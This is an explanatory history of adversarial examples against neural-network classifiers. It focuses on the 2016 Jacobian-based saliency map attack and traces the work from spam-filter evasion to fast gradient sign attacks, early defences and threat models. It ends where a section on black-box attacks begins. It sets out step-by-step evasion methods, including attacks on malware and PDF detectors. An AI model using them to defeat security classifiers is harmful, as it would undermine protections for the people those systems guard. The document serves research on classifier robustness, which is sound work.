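# Adversarial examples and trust in learned classifiers: the 2016 Jacobian-based attack and what followed

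## Classifiers, gradients and the first adversarial examples, 2004 to 2015

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although people still classify it correctly. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. In one early case, a change too faint to notice led an image-recognition network to label a picture of a vehicle as an ostrich. Adversarial examples are a security concern because spam filters, malware detectors and driverless cars use classifiers that somebody may want to fool. They also raise the question of how far good results on ordinary test data justify trust in what a model has learned.

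*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), one of the best-known ways of making adversarial examples. The paper appeared at a conference in 2016. The attack uses the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Attackers of spam filters had been using a simpler form of the same information for more than a decade.

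### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input, written as a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For a greyscale image the numbers are pixel intensities, usually scaled between 0 and 1, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

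The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, and researchers usually report that probability as the model's confidence.

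During training, an algorithm sets the network's weights by comparing its outputs with the correct labels on a large set of examples. The algorithm computes a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight shows which way to adjust that weight, and a procedure called backpropagation computes all of these derivatives efficiently.

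Researchers then measure accuracy on test examples kept out of training. A network cannot have memorised those, so a high score looked like good evidence that it had learned something general about the classes. Most of the work on adversarial examples uses three datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in 28-by-28 greyscale. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, with each picture represented as a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains over 14 million labelled images, and an annual competition used a subset of about 1.2 million in 1,000 categories.

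Progress on ImageNet was fast. The competition scored models by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a model's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the deep network AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 4.94%, below the human error of 5.1% given in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). That human figure describes only one annotator, who had practised on the categories; a second annotator got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample. By this measure networks had caught up with people, but the test images resembled the training data, and nobody had picked them to cause mistakes.

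### Derivatives and the Jacobian

The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A derivative of 4 means that raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.04. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights while the examples stay fixed, but an attacker can hold the weights fixed and take derivatives with respect to the input.

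The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Take a toy classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. Let the logit of A be 4x₁ − 2x₂ and the logit of B be x₁ + 3x₂. The Jacobian of the logits is then:

| | Change per unit of x₁ | Change per unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 4 | −2 |
| Logit of B | 1 | 3 |

At the input (0.6, 0.3) the logits are 1.8 and 1.5, softmax gives A a probability of 0.57, and the classifier returns A. The second column shows that raising x₂ lowers A's logit and raises B's. Moving x₂ from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the logits to 1.6 and 1.8, so the classifier returns B. Raising x₁ would have strengthened A.

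One can also take the Jacobian of the probabilities. At the same starting point, the derivative of A's probability is about 0.73 with respect to x₁ and −1.22 with respect to x₂. B's derivatives have the opposite signs because the two probabilities sum to one. The derivative predicts that the step of 0.1 in x₂ will lower A's probability from 0.574 to 0.452. The true value is 0.450, slightly different because softmax is curved and its derivative changes along the step. In a deep network the whole matrix changes from one input to the next, so an attacker who takes large steps has to recompute it along the way. Papernot and colleagues call this matrix the forward derivative.

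### Measuring a perturbation

Calling a change small requires a way to measure its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures in common use. L0 is the number of features that change, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature.

Suppose an attacker alters a four-pixel image by raising one pixel by 0.3 and lowering another by 0.4. Two pixels change, so the L0 size of the perturbation is 2. The L2 size is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5, and the L-infinity size is the largest single change, 0.4. If the attacker instead changes all four pixels by 0.25 each, the L2 size is still 0.5, but the L0 size rises to 4 and the L-infinity size falls to 0.25. An attack can therefore be small by one measure and large by another, so a claim that a model resists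 small perturbations means little unless it specifies the measure. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Attacks on classifiers began with email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. It scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer who knows the scores can add the words that lower the total most. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when the spammer did nothing. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

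Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account, and it missed only 93 messages with added words. This improvement depended on its designers knowing the spammer's costs and method. When both sides kept adapting, the contest never settled. Words that helped the spammer in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the other assumption, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer it.

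Naive Bayes is a linear classifier here because it adds up one contribution per word. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early researchers, linear filters were widely known to be weak before 2010, and many people thought nonlinear classifiers would be safer. A 2013 experiment gave some evidence for this. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files through. They suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence of how well a nonlinear classifier would resist an attack designed for it.

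Such an attack followed the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov. It used the gradient, the list of derivatives of a single output with respect to all the inputs. The algorithm computes the gradient of the detector's "malicious" score, moves the input a short step in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. If a step takes the input beyond the permitted distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to that distance. An optional term steers the search towards inputs that resemble known legitimate files.

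On MNIST they changed an image of a 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7, although it only weakly resembled a 7. The PDF experiment was more realistic. The detector counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because that might break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's parameters and instead computed gradients on a surrogate model that the attacker had trained on 100 files.

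Neural networks appeared much more robust in these tests because their output hardly changed over large regions of the input space. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. The attack fooled them far more often with the extra term to guide the search, which showed that evading files existed but the plain gradient had not led to them.

### The discovery in image networks

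In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network assign it to a different class. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to find out what deep networks had learned. They expected the changes to affect the background or the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

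This was a surprise, Szegedy and colleagues explained, because researchers had assumed that a network which classified an image correctly would do the same for every image very close to it, since a tiny change to the pixels does not normally change what a picture shows. They tested this assumption by searching for the perturbation with the smallest L2 size that made the network output a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The exact problem is too hard to solve for a deep network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based algorithm, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the chosen class. They adjusted the weighting to find the smallest perturbation that still produced that class.

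The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. AlexNet classified assorted photographs correctly, but labelled them as ostriches after changes that were typically less than 1% of the pixel range. On MNIST, the accuracy of a network with a test error of 1.54% fell to zero after an average change of 0.065 per pixel (the L2 size of the change divided by 28, the square root of the number of pixels). Random noise did far less harm, leaving a network's accuracy at 51% even when it was strong enough to make the digits hard for a person to read.

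Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, an effect now known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network on each half. Examples made for one network gave the other an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The effect was modest, but when they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.8% for noise of that size. Networks trained on different images evidently shared some weaknesses, so these could not all be accidents of one training run.

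Their guess about the cause was that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets" in the space of images. These pockets would be so rare that a test set would hardly ever include an image from one, yet so densely scattered that almost every image lies close to one, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. Many readers linked this explanation to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. But the paper also reported that a purely linear classifier of MNIST digits could be fooled by an average change of just 0.062 per pixel, about the same as for the deep networks, which is hard to square with nonlinearity being the cause.

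### The linearity argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas the earlier explanation had blamed nonlinearity.

Their argument starts with a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the score rises most when they add ε to inputs with positive weights and subtract ε from inputs with negative weights. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

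For an MNIST image, n is 784. If the average weight has size 0.1 and each input moves by 0.1, each input contributes 0.01 on average, but together they move the score by 7.84. If the score is the difference between two logits, this multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 2,500, enough to raise a class's probability from 1% to 96%. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is still 0.1. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the same average weight and shift would move the score by 30.72.

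Random noise moves the score far less because the 784 shifts have random signs and mostly cancel out. With every weight of size 0.1, the score typically moves by about 0.28, or 1/28 of what the attacker achieves with shifts of the same size.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough, since designers favour components such as the ReLU precisely because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. This suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes the gradient of the cost with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the cost:

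perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of the cost with respect to the input)

The method needs only one gradient computation, while the L-BFGS search needs many. On a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On the full MNIST test set, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Both results used an ε of 0.25, a plainly visible change equal to a quarter of the full pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can read the altered digits easily. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

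Goodfellow and colleagues also tested rival explanations. If the errors came from quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should remove them, but an ensemble of twelve still got 91.1% of the adversarial examples wrong. The results also counted against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. When they moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. Such broad regions would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models that learn similar weights from similar data should fail in similar directions. The evidence only partly supported this account of transfer. On examples that both models got wrong, a linear classifier chose the same wrong class as a deep network 84.6% of the time, but even a strongly nonlinear model did so 54.3%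 of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not account for every shared mistake.

They also concluded that these classifiers, despite their test accuracy, had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and had built a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data but fails elsewhere. The experiments establish that the classifiers fail, but whether this means the networks had missed the concepts altogether is much harder to settle.

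By the end of 2015 linearity was the leading explanation for adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues cited both linearity and the imperfect generalisation that comes from training on a finite set of examples, and in 2016 Carlini and Wagner still wrote that the linearity hypothesis appeared to be true. Later measurements counted against it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the fast gradient sign direction than along random ones. By then researchers had begun to look for the cause in the data as well as in the networks.

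## The Jacobian-based attack of 2016, step by step

### A network with two inputs

Papernot and colleagues posted their paper online in November 2015 and presented it in Saarbrücken the following March at the first IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. They introduced the method on a network small enough to plot, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each unit passes its weighted sum through the sigmoid function, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They trained the network to compute logical AND, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the AND of the rounded inputs, so 0.7 AND 0.3 is 0, while 0.8 AND 0.6 is 1.

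At the input (1, 0.37), the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. At (1, 0.43), it outputs 0.95, which rounds to 1. The correct answer is still 0, because the second input also rounds to (1, 0), so changing one number by 0.06 has produced an adversarial example. Between these two points, the output rises about 14 times as fast as the number being changed. When either number is close to 0, the derivative is small, and small changes barely affect the output. An attacker who knows the derivatives can therefore find the sensitive regions without searching the whole input space.

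Along this edge of the input square, the network switches from 0 to 1 at about 0.4, but the rounding rule switches at 0.5. The network therefore misclassifies any input between those two values, whether or not an attacker chose it.

### What was new

The Jacobian-based attack takes the derivatives of the network's outputs, one set for each class, and changes a few features by as much as possible. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 instead takes the derivative of the training loss and changes every pixel by the same small amount.

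The Jacobian of the logits shows separately how changing a pixel affects the class an attacker wants and each of its rivals. The gradient of the standard classification loss combines these effects, because it is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, with weights that depend on the current probabilities. From this sum alone, the attacker cannot tell whether changing the pixel would raise the desired class or lower its rivals.

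This was only partly a break with earlier work, though Papernot and colleagues presented it as one. Biggio and colleagues had already followed the gradient of a detector's output in 2013. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), posted in the same month as the Jacobian paper, also used the derivatives of the class outputs. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, finds the nearest class boundary, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes. It stops at any wrong class and spreads the change over the whole image. Papernot and colleagues added a way to reach one chosen class while changing few features.

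The toy classifier from the previous section shows how these approaches differ. Its logits are 4x₁ − 2x₂ for class A and x₁ + 3x₂ for class B, so at (0.6, 0.3) A leads by 0.3. The table gives the smallest change of each kind that makes the two logits equal. Any further step in the same direction changes the answer to B.

| Kind of change | Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
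| Equal steps in both features (fast gradient sign) | −0.0375 | +0.0375 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.0375 |
| Shortest distance to the boundary (DeepFool) | −0.026 | +0.044 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| One feature only (Jacobian-based attack) | 0 | +0.06 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Each attack does best by its own measure. Papernot and colleagues preferred to keep L0 small because they were also considering inputs other than images. A malware file is harder to alter than a picture, and they expected an attack that needs few changes to suit such inputs better.

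### Computing the Jacobian

The attack needs the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. A pixel affects the outputs only through the layers in between, so the calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. Write H for the list of outputs of one layer. A unit in the next layer, with weights w, bias b and nonlinear activation function f, computes f(w · H + b). By the chain rule, the unit's derivative with respect to a given pixel is:

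derivative of the unit = f′(w · H + b) × (w · derivative of H)

Here f′ is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current value, and "derivative of H" is the list of the previous layer's derivatives with respect to the same pixel. In the first hidden layer, the term in brackets is the unit's weight on that pixel. Each layer's results feed into the formula for the next.

Suppose two hidden units have weights of 2 and 3 on a pixel, and their activation functions have slopes of 0.25 and 0.1 at the current input. Their derivatives with respect to the pixel are 0.5 and 0.3. If an output unit gives them weights of 4 and 5 and has a slope of 0.2, its derivative is 0.2 × (4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3), or 0.7.

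An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and ten possible classes, so the matrix contains 7,840 derivatives. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative because they compute it forwards from the pixels. Backpropagation starts at the output, but running it ten times, once per class, would produce the same matrix; only the amount of computation would differ.

The method works only on networks without loops and with differentiable activation functions, which backpropagation already requires. The attacker must also know every weight and bias, but does not need the training data. This is the second-strongest type of attacker in the paper's classification.

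### The adversarial saliency map

The next step is to turn 7,840 derivatives into a choice of pixels. Papernot and colleagues adapted the saliency map, a visualisation method used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). That paper computed the derivative of one class's score with respect to each pixel and displayed the sizes of the derivatives as an image. The bright areas tended to show where the object was. Simonyan and colleagues also pointed out that these pixels needed the least change to affect the score the most.

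An attacker needs to know more than the size of the effect. The direction matters, and so does what happens to the other classes. For each feature i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target class's output, and let bᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The adversarial saliency map for increasing features gives each one the score:

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0

S(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ| otherwise

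The first condition excludes features that would lower the target class's output when increased. The second excludes those that would raise the combined output of the other classes. Each remaining feature's score is the product of the sizes of these two effects, so a strong effect on the target class can make up for a weak effect on the other classes.

A second map scores features that the attacker could decrease, and it simply reverses the signs:

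S(i) = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0

S(i) = |aᵢ| × bᵢ otherwise

In the toy classifier, with B as the target, raising x₂ by one unit adds 3 to B's logit and subtracts 2 from A's, so x₂ scores 6 on the first map. Raising x₁ by one unit adds 1 to B's logit but 4 to A's, so x₁ scores zero. It also scores zero on the second map, because lowering x₁ would lower B's logit. But lowering x₁ by 0.1 would subtract 0.4 from A's logit and only 0.1 from B's, which would bring B closer to winning. The two sign conditions therefore exclude some changes that would help.

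### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

With ten classes the conditions become harder to satisfy, because bᵢ is then a sum over nine other classes. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, point to this sum as the usual reason that a single pixel fails. Papernot and colleagues also found that very few pixels qualified on their own, so they scored pixels two at a time, adding up the derivatives of both before applying the conditions. Their example uses these numbers:

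| Pixels raised | Effect on the target class | Effect on all other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The first pixel fails because it very slightly raises the other classes, even though it strongly raises the target. The second greatly lowers the other classes but also lowers the target a little. Together they are a very good choice because each offsets the other's small flaw.

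Larger groups would allow more of this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million groups of three.

### Logits or probabilities

The saliency map can use the derivatives of either the logits or the softmax probabilities. The choice matters because the probabilities sum to one, so any gain for the target is an equal loss for the other classes combined, and bᵢ is −aᵢ. The second condition then adds nothing to the first, the score is the square of aᵢ, and the best pair consists of the two pixels with the largest aᵢ. Searching over pairs is useful only when the attack uses the logits, which can all rise or fall together.

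Papernot and colleagues used the logits instead of the softmax output because, they said, the softmax produces extreme derivatives that make it harder to see how the network responds to different inputs. They reported better results without it. Simonyan and colleagues had also used the logits, but their reason was that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted images that showed the class itself.

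Carlini and Wagner argued that using the logits has a serious drawback, because the map adds up the changes in all the other logits as if they mattered equally. Suppose raising a pixel would add 10 to the target's logit and 15 to the logit of the least likely class. The attack rejects the pixel because the other logits rise overall. But if the least likely class had a logit of −100, raising it to −85 would leave its probability at practically zero, so the pixel would have been an excellent choice. Carlini and Wagner were surprised that the logit version worked at all on ordinary networks.

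Later tests give little support to a general preference for logits, since the probability version changed fewer pixels in three of four comparisons. Wiyatno and Xu attacked undefended networks and counted only the easiest target class for each image. On MNIST, the logit version changed 52.0 pixels on average and the probability version 17.9. Carlini and Wagner's comparable figures were much closer, at 20 and 17. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed fewer changes with logits (20 against 25), but Wiyatno and Xu needed far more (42.2 against 15.5). The differences between the two papers suggest that the result depends heavily on the network and the implementation.

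### The full procedure and its cost

The attacker begins with a correctly classified image and a target class, and sets two further numbers. One is the largest share of pixels that the attack may change, which the paper calls the maximum distortion. The other is θ, the amount added to each chosen pixel. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Classify the current image, and stop if the network returns the target class.
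2. Stop if the attack has used up its allowed number of steps, or if no pixels remain to choose from.
3. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
4. Score every pair of remaining pixels and pick the pair with the highest score.
5. Add θ to both pixels, and remove from the search any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
6. Go back to the first step.

In the main experiments θ was +1, so each chosen pixel became fully white in one step and was then removed from the search. The published pseudocode does not cover the case in which no pair satisfies both conditions, but Wiyatno and Xu's version stops when that happens.

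The algorithm takes the pair of pixels that looks best at each step and never reverses a choice, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest set of pixels, and in practice it often does not. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner's sparse attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the logit version of the Jacobian-based attack changed 56.

Each step changes two pixels, so a limit of 14.5% of the 784 pixels allows at most 56 steps, or 112 pixels. At 306,936 pairs per step, a full run scores at most about 17 million pairs. Papernot and colleagues produced each adversarial example in less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor. Building the saliency maps took most of the computing time.

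The number of pairs to search grows with the square of the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 features and about 11 billion pairs, roughly 37,000 times as many as an MNIST digit. According to the 2016 paper, there was no reason why the method should not work well on larger networks. But when Carlini and Wagner tried it on ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, they estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) operations, and they could not run it. They added that the success rate "falls off dramatically" without the search over pairs, so they recorded the attack as failing on every ImageNet image. Several later variants, including those in *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) and *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), reduced the search time or the number of pixels changed.

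### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early network for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by a layer of 500 units and a softmax over the ten digits. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test set correctly.

The researchers began with ten images, one of each digit, and tried to make the classifier label each image as each of the nine other digits, with no limit on how many pixels they could change. All 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest took a single step and changed 2 pixels, while the hardest changed 108.

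The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, with nine targets per image and a limit of 14.5% on the share of pixels changed. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded, and these changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. A higher limit would have made little difference to the success rate. Results were almost identical across the three sets. The success rate was 97.05% on both the training and the test images, so the network was no more resistant to attack on images it had been trained on than on new ones.

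These perturbations are small only in the number of pixels they change. Turning 32 black pixels white gives an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 size of about 5.7. A fast gradient sign perturbation with an ε of 0.25 has an L2 size of up to 7, spread over the whole image. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found with L-BFGS had an average L2 size of about 1.8. The white specks are easy to see, so these images fail the requirement, given at one point in the paper, that people be unable to notice the perturbation. They do meet the weaker requirement that people can still read the digit, which most of the volunteers in the paper's study could.

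Smaller steps would have been less conspicuous, but Papernot and colleagues found that the attack then changed more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu later measured this trade-off by moving pixels 0.1 at a time, up to a total of 0.5. All the versions of the attack they tested changed more pixels, but the perturbations had a smaller L2 norm.

Darkening pixels worked less well. With θ set to −1, the attack succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 3.62% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggested that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise the target digit. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there are far fewer pixels to darken. The result also depends on the test conditions. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on the number of pixels changed and counted only the easiest target. They succeeded on every MNIST image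 by darkening pixels, at least when they used the probability version against an undefended network.

Papernot and colleagues also ran the attack on a black image, once with each digit as the target. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly resembled those digits, and they took this as evidence that the saliency map finds the features the network uses to recognise a class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attacks, none of the results was recognisable. The network evidently classifies some patterns as digits even though they look nothing like them, and a more efficient search finds these patterns. The resemblance in the first test may therefore come more from how the older attack searches than from the features an image must have for the network to classify it as a digit.

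All of the 2016 results come from one small network and one dataset of white digits on a black background. The attacker knew every weight, and the paper did not test whether the altered digits would fool any other network. The high success rate shows how vulnerable this classifier was to an attacker with complete access, but it is much weaker evidence about larger networks, natural photographs or attackers who know less.

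### Easy and hard digits

About 2.9% of the attempts failed, and the failure rate depended on the digits involved. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, and 1 and 7 were very hard. This is probably partly because this version of the attack can only add white pixels. A 1 is mostly a single stroke, so adding to it can produce many other digits, but the attack can't remove parts of an 8 to leave a 1.

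Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found another reason some combinations were difficult. These combinations needed more changes to move the image out of its original class, but from there they reached the target in about as many changes as the easy ones. The network was more confident about some digits than others, and overcoming that confidence required changing more pixels.

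To compare combinations of source and target digit, they defined a measure called hardness. They ran the attack at nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and recorded the success rate τ and the average distortion ε at each. The hardness of turning source digit s into target digit t is the area under the curve of distortion against success rate:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε dτ

For example, suppose that at three successive limits an attack succeeds 20%, 60% and 100% of the time, with average distortions of 1%, 3% and 5%. Between the first two limits, the success rate rises by 0.4 and the distortion averages 2%, which contributes 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. The next interval contributes 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, so the hardness is 2.4. This measure takes more into account than the average distortion at a single limit, which gives little information about the images that the attack failed to change.

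However, hardness can be misleadingly low when the attack often fails, because the area covers only the success rates that the attack reaches. If the success rates had been 10%, 30% and 50% with the same distortions, the hardness would have been only 1.2, even though the attack would have succeeded less often. Hardness is therefore a useful comparison only if the highest limit is generous enough for nearly every attempt to succeed.

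Hardness is also of limited use to a defender, who can calculate it only after running thousands of attacks. Papernot and colleagues wanted a way to predict which images were vulnerable. After trying several complicated formulas, they settled on a simple count taken from the saliency map at the first step of the attack. They called it the adversarial distance from an image x to a target class t:

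A(x, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive saliency score) / (total number of features)

If 78 of the 784 pixels have a positive score, the distance is about 0.90. A distance closer to 1 means the attacker has fewer useful pixels to start with, so the attack should be harder. The experiments used pairs of pixels, as the attack does. The distances, averaged over 1,000 images, varied across the digits in a pattern similar to that of the hardness values. The paper shows the two patterns side by side but gives no number for how closely they agree.

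They also proposed using the smallest adversarial distance over all images and targets to measure a whole network's robustness. This is risky because the count ignores how strong each pixel's effect is, so an image with a few very powerful pixels would look safe. The measure also relies only on the derivatives at the starting image. A network whose output is flat around its training images would have derivatives of zero there and get a perfect score of 1, even if a slightly larger step would fool it. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues tested in 2013 had nearly flat regions of this kind but still had adversarial examples.

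### First ideas for defence

The paper left the design of defences to later work but suggested two approaches. One was to detect altered images before acting on the network's answer. Papernot and colleagues noticed that the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for the adversarial examples than for the original digits. This is because the attack scatters dozens of lone white pixels over the black background, and each one differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, which adds 4 to the total.

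They warned that there was no reason to expect this to work in other settings. The attack had also not been designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the test could favour pixels next to existing strokes. According to the paper, an earlier proposal to clean up the input with a second network before classification had failed in a similar way, because an attacker can treat the two networks as one and attack the combination.

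A later detector, described in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), used the same irregularity. It classified each image twice, once as received and once after smoothing it or reducing its range of colours, and rejected the image if the two answers differed too much. Smoothing removes isolated specks but leaves a digit readable, so it tends to change the network's answer only on altered images. Against eleven attacks, including the Jacobian-based one, the combined detector caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while wrongly rejecting about 5% of ordinary images. None of the eleven attacks was designed to evade the detector, though, and Xu and colleagues said they could not guarantee that it would stop an attacker who adapted to it.

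The other approach was to change the training. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST training set, trained a new network, and attacked it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. Compared with the main experiment, that means roughly 90% success instead of 97%, and about 43 changed pixels instead of 32. They called the result preliminary but thought it suggested that such training could make networks more robust.

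## What the attacker knows and wants: threat models from 2016 to 2026

The 97% success rate of the Jacobian-based attack applies to an attacker who knows every weight in the network and may turn up to 14.5% of the pixels white. Security researchers call such a description a threat model. It states what the attacker wants, knows about the system and can do to it. A claim that a classifier is robust means nothing without a threat model, because the same classifier can resist one attacker well and fail every time against another.

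Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested the strongest defence then known for MNIST digits, a network built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker change the background by any amount, as long as the strokes of the digit and the pixels next to them stayed the same. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero.

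### The grid of 2016

The paper that introduced the Jacobian-based attack also sorted attackers by their goals and their knowledge. It covered only attacks on a finished network and left out attackers who tamper with the training. Papernot and colleagues listed four goals, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Confidence reduction: make the network less sure of its answer.
2. Misclassification: make it give any wrong answer.
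3. Targeted misclassification: produce some input, which may look like nothing at all, that the network assigns to a chosen class.
4. Source/target misclassification: take a particular input, such as an image of a 7, and make the network assign it to a chosen class, such as 3.

Most later papers use "targeted attack" for the fourth goal. The other side of the grid has five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the attacker has |
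|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The weights, the training data and the training method |
| Architecture | The layers, activation functions, weights and biases |
| Training data | Data from the same source as the network's own, but no knowledge of the network |
| Oracle | The ability to submit inputs and see the answers |
| Samples | A record of inputs and answers, with no power to choose the inputs |

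Papernot and colleagues compared the oracle level to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which a codebreaker can have any message encrypted and study the result. The samples level resembles a known-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker has only intercepted pairs of messages and their encrypted versions. They expected samples to be useful only in very large numbers.

The Jacobian-based attack combines the hardest goal with the second-highest level of knowledge. The paper acknowledges that its ranking of knowledge levels is only loose. An attacker with training data and one with query access each have something the other lacks, and which is more dangerous depends on the system.

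Researchers now usually reduce the five levels to two, based on whether the attacker knows the network's weights (white-box) or not (black-box). In 2015 black-box attacks looked much less practical, because the attacker still seemed to need a good set of labelled data.

### Training a surrogate on the target's own answers

Biggio and colleagues had attacked a PDF detector through a surrogate in 2013, but they trained the surrogate on files they had collected separately. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, first posted in February 2016, got the labels from the target itself. Their attacker sees only the class that the target returns for each input, without any probabilities. The attack has seven steps:

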